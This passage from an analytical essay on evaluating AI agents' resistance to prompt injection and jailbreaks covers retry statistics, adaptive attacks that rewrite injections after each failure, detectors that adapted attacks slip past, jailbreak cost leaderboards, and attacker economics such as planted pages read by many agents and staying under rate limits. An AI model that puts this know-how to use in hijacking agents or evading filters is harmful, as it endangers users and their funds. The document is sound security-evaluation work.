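For every model, the total number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. That total includes repeated successes in scenarios that someone had already broken, so the chance of success within k attempts may not have risen at the same pace. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 for each of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13.

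That gap may partly reflect participants' behavior as well as differences between the scenarios, because participants chose where to spend their effort, learned as they went and reused attacks that worked. They also knew the exact action they had to cause and could see the agent's earlier conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type.

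Success also depends heavily on the attack's wording. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on the models where they had first worked, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If every text had the same chance of around 1%, only about one rerun in 100 would have worked. Evidently, a few texts are very effective and most are nearly useless, so it makes much more sense to resend a text that has worked than one that has failed.

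### Figures for a single attempt

Many public results still cover only one attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes the chance of a break within one attempt for 54 models among its headline figures. For a competition in November 2026, it reports break rates per attempt from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. An average rate of 0.3% per attempt could mean anything from a 0.3% to a 26% chance of at least one break within 100 attempts, even if the attacker learns nothing.

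Ranking agents by a single attempt can also put them in the wrong order for an attacker who can retry. Suppose each attack on one agent has a p = 1% chance of success in every scenario, while attacks on another agent always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. The first agent has half the second's success rate on one attempt, but within 100 independent attempts an attacker succeeds in 63% of the first agent's scenarios and 2% of the second's.

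Testers sometimes make many attempts but publish only the average success rate. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with improved safeguards. If attempts were independent, the share of environments with at least one success could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%. Anthropic must have had the data to calculate that share, and customers would have learned much more from it.

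Other developers have published less. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how success changed over repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only relative improvements. Both models are now old, and the companies may have since changed what they publish.

### What does a clean test prove?

A test with no successes can still leave plenty of room for a persistent attacker. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that testers can't rule out at 95% confidence:

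Highest remaining p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent resists all 300 attempts in a test, the 95% upper bound on p, the attacker's chance of success per attempt, is about 1%. An agent with a higher p would have been hijacked at least once in more than 95% of such tests. But at p = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so even an agent that resists all 300 attempts could be one that a patient attacker would probably hijack.

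Ruling that out takes many more attempts. To show with 95% confidence that success within k attempts is no higher than s, a tester needs this many clean results:

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s)

For a limit of 5% within 100 attempts, n is about 5,840.

Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed a test copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 and had written rules against following instructions in emails. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. If the attempts were independent, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is at most 0.05% for a single attempt and at most 4.9% for another 100 similar attempts.

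This is good evidence that crude attacks on a well-instructed agent now rarely work. But the true limit is probably higher than 0.05%, because people tend to send several versions of one idea. If the 6,000 emails contained only 300 distinct ideas, and all versions of an idea worked or failed together, the emails would count as only 300 attempts and the limit would go back up to 1%. The challenge also tested only one agent with one secret, so it doesn't cover attacks that aim to make payments or delete files.

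The same problem arises when a tester spreads attempts over several targets. Suppose a tester sends ten emails to each of 30 randomly chosen assistants, and none of the 300 works. Even if 9.5% of all assistants were vulnerable to every email, a sample of 30 would include none of them one time in 20. Testing more assistants would lower that chance, but sending more emails to the same 30 wouldn't.

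### Predicting success beyond the tested number

Up to the tested number of attempts, no assumption about the spread of p is necessary. If a target fell c times in n interchangeable attempts, its estimated success within k attempts is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two successes in 200 attempts give an estimated 9.8% chance of at least one success in k = 10 attempts. The tester calculates this chance for each target and then averages the results. Putting the average p into the retry formula instead would overstate success whenever p differs between targets.

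Beyond n attempts, it is safest to give a range. If the probability of success within k attempts is s, then the probability within m times as many attempts is at least s and at most 1 − (1 − s)^m. For Fable 5.1, a 1.0% success rate within 15 attempts implies a rate between 1.0% and 6.5% within 100. But the 1.0% comes from only five successes, so the true single-attempt rate could plausibly be as high as 0.16%, which would raise the upper end to 15%.

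The accuracy of a fitted curve's predictions depends on the targets that were never breached during the test. A target with no successes in ten attempts might have a p of 10% or 0.001%, and ten attempts provide little evidence about which. A beta distribution chosen to match Opus 4.5's results at one and ten attempts predicts a success rate of about 85% within 100 attempts. The measured rate was 63%, so the curve greatly overestimated the attacker's success against this model, even though it allowed for easy and hard targets.

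Testers can reasonably extrapolate an attacker's success rate to more attempts if they have made many attempts on each target, the curve has accurately predicted held-out results, and the extrapolation is modest, such as from 100 attempts to 200 rather than from 10 to 1,000. The model, its filters and the pool of attacks must also stay the same, because changing any of them can change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

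The attacker must also be able to make the larger number of attempts in practice. During the OpenClaw challenge, Google suspended an account because it was receiving too many emails. An ordinary limit on incoming mail can make success within 10,000 attempts irrelevant, but only if the attacker has to send every email to the same inbox.

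## How much does a fixed test miss when the attacker adapts?

The retry formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, p. An attacker who rewrites the message after each failure is trying to raise p. Suppose a malicious email works on the small practice's assistant one time in 200, and the attacker rewords it until it works one time in five. Sending ten of the reworded emails gives an 89% chance of at least one success, compared with 4.9% for ten of the original.

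### Replaying, retrying and revising

A replay test sends the agent a fixed set of known attacks, once each. A retry test sends the same attacks repeatedly, so an attack that fails at first can succeed later by chance. In an adaptive test, the attacker looks at how the agent responded and revises the attack.

Only an adaptive test measures the risk from an attacker who knows the defence. A filter that blocked only the 1,000 attack texts in a public benchmark would get a perfect result in a replay test. It would also get a perfect result in a retry test, because it would block the same text every time. But anyone who knew how the filter worked could get past it by changing a few words.

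*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the developers then change the defence, the old result no longer counts and they need to test with a new attack. An attacker can learn about the defence from documentation or by watching how the agent responds.

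### Seven browser agents and 1,024 tasks

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much adapting helps attackers against browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user. Most of the attacks are real injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026, with the surrounding text rewritten to remove private information. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent.

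The adaptive test used a sample of 1,024 tasks, each run in a sandbox with the tools, files and messages the agent would need. Each task had a legitimate request from the user, a goal for the attacker, and a check, written in advance, for whether the attacker had reached that goal. The first attempt used the original injection. After a failure, one language model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. The rewriter could change the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The sandbox was then reset for the next attempt. The search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

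| Agent | Original attack | Within 64 attempts, with revision | Goal: alter the answer | Goal: change application state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
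| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

All figures are shares of tasks, and the last two columns give results after revision. A buyer who relied on the original attacks would have preferred GPT-5.5 to Sonnet 5. Those attacks succeeded on 5 tasks against GPT-5.5 and 21 against Sonnet 5, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But after adaptation, GPT-5.5 failed on more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 is a more extreme case. It tied for second best on the fixed test and came last on the adaptive one. Across the seven agents, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.33.

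Adapting the attacks doesn't always change how models rank. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four other models on two older benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks, adapted attacks succeeded more often against every model, but the ranking stayed the same. On InjecAgent, fixed attacks worked in 8 of 248 cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9 of 248 against Qwen3.5-27B, too few successes to tell the two models apart. Adapted attacks worked in 90% of cases against DeepSeek and 65% against Qwen.

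The kind of goal mattered most for the two strongest agents. To alter an answer, an attacker only needs the agent to tell the user something false, while changing application state requires the agent to use a tool, for instance to send a message. Sonnet 5 was about five times as vulnerable to attacks on its answers as to attacks on application state, whereas Kimi K2 was almost equally vulnerable to both. Judging by the percentages, 291 of the tasks required a change of state, so Sonnet 5's 7.9% on those tasks represents 23 successful attacks. Attacks on application state matter more for an assistant that can pay invoices. A user would often miss them, because the agent usually still does what the user asked. In a separate run on Flash-Lite with a detector in place, the agent also completed the user's request in 182 of 194 successful attacks on application state.

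### How much of the rise is due to revision?

The experiment had no group in which the attacker resent the original injection 64 times, so the rise combines retries with revision. The retry formula can still partly separate the two, because it gives the most that independent retries could achieve for a given average rate. For GPT-5.5, 64 retries at 0.49% would succeed on at most 27% of tasks. That rate is based on only five successes, but even a true rate of 1.1% would give a maximum of about 51%. The measured rate was 65%, so revision clearly helped. For Sonnet 5, the maximum is 73% and the measured rate was 31%, so it is unclear how much of its rise came from revision.

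A fixed test can also exaggerate the value of a defence. The researchers trained a small detector on their collection of attacks and used it to screen every page before Flash-Lite read it:

| | Without detector | With detector | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original attack | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

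The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but nearly all the successful adapted attacks were on pages it let through. It still slowed the attacker down, which matters if attempts are expensive or likely to raise an alarm. It also blocked some harmless pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

These rates are for a well-informed attacker. The rewriting models received a detailed account of each failure and could try again under identical conditions, while someone attacking a stranger's agent might get no feedback. But an attacker can often buy access to the same product and test attacks privately before sending one to the victim.

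### Defences that looked strong

Image classifier researchers had already met this problem. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and by 2020 the designers of nearly all new defences against such changes were running their own adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all 13 of the defences they examined. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

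That conclusion now looks too strong, because a language model can read about a failure and try a different approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, using three automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with an automated search.

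The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini alone and with each of seven defences. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate in all eight setups, while the automated search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. The fixed results therefore gave no basis for choosing between the defences.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker further. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced, and flags an attack if the agent takes the same actions again. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of this method, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

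Some designs hold up better. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such systems suit only a limited range of tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. An adaptive attacker succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those needed for the user's request.

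### When does a metric survive adaptation?

A metric survives adaptation if it estimates the best result an attacker can reach within a stated budget, and if publishing it doesn't make it misleading. The quantity to estimate is:

V(B) = the highest chance of success among all attacks that cost no more than B

The budget B covers attempts, time, money, skill and access. V(B) applies to one version of one agent, with its tools and defences, and to one attacker goal. A replay test instead estimates how often a particular list of texts works, and that rate can fall to zero while V(B) stays the same.

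Once the metric is published, developers can see how to improve their score. If the mail assistant's developer sees a high V(B) for false payments and requires a person to approve each payment in a separate app, V(B) will probably fall, and the assistant will be safer. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse the benchmark's attacks, the replay score will improve, but an attacker who writes new ones may succeed as often as before. It is therefore worth checking, for any metric, whether the easiest way to improve the score also makes a successful attack less likely.

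### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Testers can't try every attack that fits the budget, and the best one they find can't be better than the best that exists. A measured rate of 30% therefore means that V(B) is at least about 30%, allowing for chance and scoring errors. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers sometimes learned to score well without achieving anything, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

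Their own results show how far below V(B) a test can fall. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in 100%. Part of that gap comes from effort, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Among participants who tried all 29, the best reached 75%. The researchers write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

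The choice of automated attacker matters just as much. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, compared several on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target and roughly equal computing power for each attacker:

| Attacker | Share of scenarios broken |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed attack, one attempt | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, refining one good attack | 68.2% |
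| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% |

The adaptive success rate measured for this model could therefore be 43% or 84%, depending on who did the testing. A broad search can also miss a weakness that a narrower one finds. The same paper describes a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker was also allowed to use that technique but evidently didn't use it enough.

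For the same reason, low adaptive rates may understate the risk. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, the fixed attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios and none of the adaptive attackers broke more than 6. This suggests that developers have made real progress. But the attackers used small open models to write their messages. The BrowseSafe++ attacks came from much stronger models, which might have broken more scenarios here.

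An attack search can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injections, tried to attack its own models with a program that learns from its successes. Against most of them the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and couldn't improve. The paper sensibly claims robustness only against fixed attacks, and says that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Running the same attacker on an undefended agent first would at least show whether it can succeed at all.

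Adaptation occasionally seems to help the defender. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that repeatedly refined attacks made some agents more cautious, although most agents did worse. This doesn't mean V(B) fell, because an attacker who can revise a message can also send the original.

### Published tests become training targets

Once a test is public, developers can train against it, deliberately or not. Attack texts end up in training data, and teams keep the changes that improve their benchmark scores. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the resulting gap on a small Qwen model. Averaged across defences, the highest success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

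Training a model on too narrow a set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which developers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, most of which followed two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks absent from the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Developers can train against an adaptive attacker too. If everyone tests with the same public program, developers will learn to stop that program, and its success rate will fall faster than V(B). Testers can slow this by adding new attackers and keeping some tasks private, but they can't prevent it entirely.

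A score needs a date and a named attacker because a later attacker with a better model might succeed more often. An attack success rate of 65% for GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret on its own. It means that in 2026 the BrowseSafe++ attacker, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 to write its messages, succeeded on 65% of 1,024 tasks within 64 attempts. The date also matters because real attacks change. *BrowseSafe++* reports that injections trying to give the agent a new role made up 21.4% of those first seen in the last quarter of 2025 and 34.8% of those first seen in the third quarter of 2026.

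### Are adaptive tests worth the trouble?

Adaptive tests cost more than replays. They are also harder to reproduce because the attacker's choices are partly random, companies update or retire the models they host, and human testers vary in how they work. Ma and colleagues criticize earlier work that relied on people for these problems, and designed AutoDojo as a cheaper alternative. It needs no access to the model's internals, makes only a few revisions per target, and is free to download. It still raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter for injections, from 0% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues used a search with more resources and reached 49% to 71% against the same filter, though on different models. A cheap adaptive test can thus show that a 0% success rate is misleading, even if the rate it finds is still far below V(B).

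Publishing every attack text, as Damianakis and Psounis have done for AutoPI, would make results easier to check, because others could replay the texts on the same version of the agent and confirm that they work. On a later version, the texts are only another fixed test, useful for catching old weaknesses that have returned.

A more serious objection is that most real attackers reuse known attacks, so adaptive tests exaggerate the danger. *BrowseSafe++* provides some evidence for this. Its 15,479 distinct injections first seen in 2026 include only 133 new combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal. Real attackers seem to vary old ideas much more often than they invent new ones. The low success rates of the original injections are also a reasonable estimate of how often copied attacks succeed against these agents. For a small practice that nobody has a particular reason to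 target, those rates may be more relevant than the adaptive ones, and a filter that stops only crude attacks is still worth having.

But attackers reuse old attacks partly because they still work somewhere. If those attacks stop working, attackers have more reason to revise them, and a language model can now do most of the rewriting. Against Flash-Lite without the detector, eight attempts were enough to succeed on 79% of tasks. Unskilled attackers can also copy from skilled ones. An expert may need many revisions to find an attack, but others can have it in a copied list a week later. In the public competition described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that broke the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

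## How should an attacker's budget be measured?

To find the best success rate an attacker can reach within a budget, a tester first has to choose a unit for the budget, such as attempts, model queries, money or hours of skilled work. Two agents can look equally secure when the budget is measured in one unit and very different when it is measured in another. The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows about the defence.

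### The cost to break a system

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, which is the least money that anyone could expect to spend on finding a flaw in it and building a working attack. Cryptographers were already estimating what an adversary with the cheapest tools and best known methods would have to spend. Schechter argued that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

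Rewards can put bounds on the cost to break a product. If a company pays $5,000 for a working attack on a competitor's product, a criminal could have bought the attack for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. To find a lower bound for its own product, the company can offer a reward for every flaw and repair each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could still find a flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to report it.

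The upper bound works well for agents. A vendor could offer a reward to anyone who tricks a test copy of the mail assistant into paying a false invoice. The lower bound is much weaker, because prompt injection often can't be fully fixed, so the reports may never stop. If they do stop, it may only be because few skilled people heard about the offer.

### Points for time, skill and access

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying security products, has a broader measure called attack potential. An evaluator adds up points for what the attacker needs:

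| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, three months 10, five months 15, over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

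A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. According to the standard, these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology.

The factors can partly replace each other. A proficient attacker with easy access who needs two weeks to reword an email until the mail assistant obeys it scores 2 for time, 3 for expertise and 1 for access, a total of 6. An expert with the same access who does it in a day scores 0 + 6 + 1 = 7, so both attacks count as Basic.

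AI disrupts these trades because it can replace both time and expertise. An attack that takes an expert five months with easy access scores 22, rated High. If a language model lets a proficient person do the same work in two weeks, the score falls to 6, although the product hasn't changed. O'Donoghue (2026), *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a set of slides from an industry group that certifies secure devices, lists "agentic AI" as a new topic under the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack.

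O'Donoghue also lists problems with a version of the method designed for smart cards, which evaluators now use on other products. It focuses on physical attacks, while connected devices mostly face remote ones, the worst of which scale to many devices. But the smart-card version improves on the general one by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from that of reusing it. This matters a lot for prompt injection, because finding a text that works may take weeks, while reusing it takes a few seconds.

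### Attempts, queries and computing power

An attempt is one occasion on which the agent reads the attacker's text. Attempts are easy to count, and they are the part of the budget a defender can limit directly. But the number needed for a success depends heavily on the attacker's skill. In Nellessen and Kachman (2026), *David vs. Goliath*, a small attacking model needed an average of 1.3 attempts per success after training, compared with about 52 for an untrained one, counting only the tasks each could solve. Ten attempts is therefore a much more generous budget for the trained model than for the untrained one.

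Attempts also vary in how much computing power they use. Damianakis and Psounis found that the same two GPUs could produce about 100 attempts per minute with their own attacker, AutoPI, but only about two with PIMiner. They compared attackers by the number of tokens the models generated, because an equal number of attempts would have given PIMiner far more computing power.

Counting model queries has the same weakness. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured jailbreaks by the number of arithmetic operations they required. On one small open model, ready-made templates needed about 41 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate. A search that tests 128 candidate wordings at each step needed about 521 trillion. Both stayed within ten counted queries, so a table of success rates at ten queries would not have shown the thirteenfold difference in computation.

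Computing power is a fairer unit for comparing automated attacks, and it doesn't change when hardware gets cheaper. It is harder to use for commercial models, whose size is usually secret, and it leaves out the work people do.

### Money

A budget measured in money can combine computing, labour and stolen accounts in one figure, which an attacker can compare with the expected gain. But different attackers pay different prices for the same resources. For example, *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which describes PIMiner, estimates that preparing the attacks used about $115 of Claude Opus 4.7 at list prices. With a subscription that covered this use, the remaining cost was about $20.

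Averages can also mislead if they cover only successful attacks. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a way of training models to resist injections, reports what an automated search spent on 80 AgentDojo tasks, with up to 800 queries per task. The last column is a rough estimate that adds the cost of failed searches, assuming each used all 800 queries at the same price per query as the successful ones.

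| Agent's model | Tasks hijacked | Mean cost, successes only | Cost per success, failures included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | $0.88 | About $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | $5.92 | About $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | $34.90 | About $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | $8.64 | About $340 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | $2.68 | About $6 |

If we count only successful attacks, GPT-5.5 looks about three times as expensive to hijack as Gemini 3.1 Pro. If we also count failures, it is more than 50 times as expensive. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which tasks can be hijacked has to pay for the failures too. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, accounts for failures by dividing average spending per target by the success rate.

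The table also shows why a success rate should be reported with a cost. Meta-SecAlign, another training-based defence, barely changed the share of tasks hijacked, but it made each successful hijack nearly seven times as expensive. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and cost into one score, which gives a success less credit the more extra queries it took. This score is useful for ranking attacks, but readers can't work out from it how much an attacker would have to spend.

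A mean can also hide cheap targets. Half the successful attacks on GPT-5.5 cost $1.44 or less, so an attacker with very little money could still hijack some tasks.

### Expert hours and inside knowledge

Measuring an attacker's budget in hours of expert work accounts for ingenuity, which computing costs leave out. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. That is a large improvement, even though testers still broke every model.

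Hours are a poor unit for comparing testers, because two experts can need very different amounts of time and both will work faster with better tools. Hours also measure only the first attacker's effort, since anyone who copies the finished text needs almost no time.

Access and knowledge are conditions rather than amounts. An attacker may or may not have a private copy of the product, see the agent's replies or know how its filter works. The Common Criteria assigns points for knowledge, with 11 for closely guarded information, slightly more than for three months of work. But if a secret leaks, other attackers no longer have to work to get it. Describing the access a tester had is clearer than converting it into money or points.

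### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, published the best-known attempt to price models' safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The five domains tested were chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

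The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which allow more than 100 million combinations. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72.

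| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average is total spending divided by the number of finds, so the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These figures don't include the cost of building the toolkit or the expert's time. The expert's combinations worked against Grok 77% of the time, compared with 6.3% for random ones, so skill can save an attacker a lot of money.

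Even within this project, the price of a jailbreak depends on the accounting method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24. The paper's more careful estimate is $206, because it discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The estimate rises to $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap first screening. The models ranked in the same order under every method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

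Working combinations may still exist when the result is "none found." If all 1,000 random combinations fail, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such combinations work. Out of 100 million, that could still be 300,000. By a similar calculation, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker searching this way would need to spend at least $14,200 on average. They give the same figure for every model and domain where the search found nothing, even though their formula includes each model's own price per query. The figure is therefore best read as a rough threshold.

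Other methods could require a much smaller budget. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and their automated judge missed about 24% of the true jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the test. Gleave mentions a universal jailbreak, found either before or after this test, that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The result is still good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common attacks much better than the other two models.

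These prices are for jailbreaking a model, so they don't show what it costs to hijack an agent. The attacker in this test is the user, and the jailbreak has to work on dozens of different requests. Someone who injects instructions into the mail assistant can't talk to it directly, but only has to get it to make one false payment.

### When does an attack pay?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers choose attacks by return on investment, so a defender can succeed by making attacks too expensive. To check whether attacks on an agent are too expensive, we need the expected cost of achieving a first success.

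Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and let N be the expected number of attempts up to the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p has to start again:

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, so N = 1/p

Expected cost to first success = c/p

This assumes that p stays the same, as in the retry formula. An attacker who keeps attacking an immune target will never succeed, however many attempts the budget allows.

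Let F be the cost of finding the attack and G the attacker's gain from one success. An attack on a single target pays on average if:

F + c/p < G

Suppose that sending the mail assistant one email costs €0.05 and the attacker keeps the whole payment. In the small practice, where one email in 200 works, the attacker spends an expected €10 on emails per success and gains €200. In the finance department, where one in three works, the attacker spends an expected €0.15 per success and gains €50,000. If the attacker can copy the text for free, both attacks are easily profitable. The attack on the practice would lose money only if its success rate fell below one in 4,000.

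The cost of finding the text matters more. If finding it takes €500 of work, the total for the practice is €510 and the attack loses money. But if the same text works as well on three such practices, the cost per practice falls to about €177 and the attack makes money. Schechter noted this kind of reuse as an exception, but it is normal for agents because many customers use the same product.

The price of an attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker stands to gain. The FAR.AI paper labels safeguards Strong if they cost more than $5,000 to break. If hijacking the finance department's assistant cost that much, a thief would still make a large profit. Some attackers, such as a government that wants one person's correspondence, don't need a profit.

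### One text, many readers

An attacker can pay once for many attempts. If N agents read a planted web page that costs c to post, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/(N × p). Suppose a page costs €5 to post and 10,000 assistants like the small practice's read it. The attacker can expect 50 successes at €0.10 each. Limits on incoming mail don't prevent this, because each user's own agent fetches the page.

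*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) gives an example with agents that trade shares. Writing a false news item with a language model costs less than a cent, and it costs the attacker nothing more when additional agents read it. In a simulation using past market data, one item caused about $16,000 of trades per agent, but the paper estimates that an attacker who traded ahead of the agents would make only about $10 from each. With 1,000 agents, that is $16 million of trades and $10,000 of profit. The break-even condition depends on the attacker's profit, but the agents' owners also care about the value of the trades.

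A test should count how many times agents read an attacker's text, because the number of texts sent can greatly understate the number of attempts. These readings may not be independent, since copies of the same product tend to respond to the same text in the same way. That makes the number of victims less predictable but doesn't change the average number.

### Rate limits and detection

When the attacker does have to reach one particular agent, a limit on attempts can make careful preparation a waste of money. If only k attempts are possible, the most an attacker can afford to spend on finding the text is:

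(1 − (1 − p)^k) × (G − c/p)

With a limit of ten emails, this comes to about €9 for the small practice and €49,000 for the finance department. The limit protects the practice from anyone who would have to develop an attack specially for it, but it hardly affects the finance department, where ten emails are almost always enough.

Limits also need to account for attackers who stay just below them. The Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal that locks for an hour after six wrong PINs and resets the count after five minutes. An attacker who enters five PINs every five minutes never triggers the lock. There are about 5,000 possible four-digit PINs, so that attacker gets in after 42 hours on average.

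Detection works differently, because it can end the attack at any point. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If d is 5%, the chance is 9% for the small practice and 91% for the finance department. An attacker who can move on to another victim for free still pays c/p per success on average, so detection discourages this attacker only if being caught is expensive. If it costs the attacker L, for example in lost accounts, another attempt is worth making only when:

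p × G > c + (1 − p) × d × L

A loss of about €19 is enough to make attacking the small practice unprofitable, but for the finance department it would take about €500,000. Detection therefore deters attackers strongly where attacks rarely work and the prize is small, but only weakly where most attackers succeed before anyone notices.

### Should there be standard budgets?

Test results would be easier to compare if everyone used the same few budgets. They might look like this, with purely illustrative numbers:

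| Budget | Money | Skill | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual | $20 | Copies published attacks | Can send the agent text |
| Funded | $10,000 | One expert for a month | Has a private copy of the product |
| State-level | $10 million | Several expert teams for a year | Knows the defences in detail |

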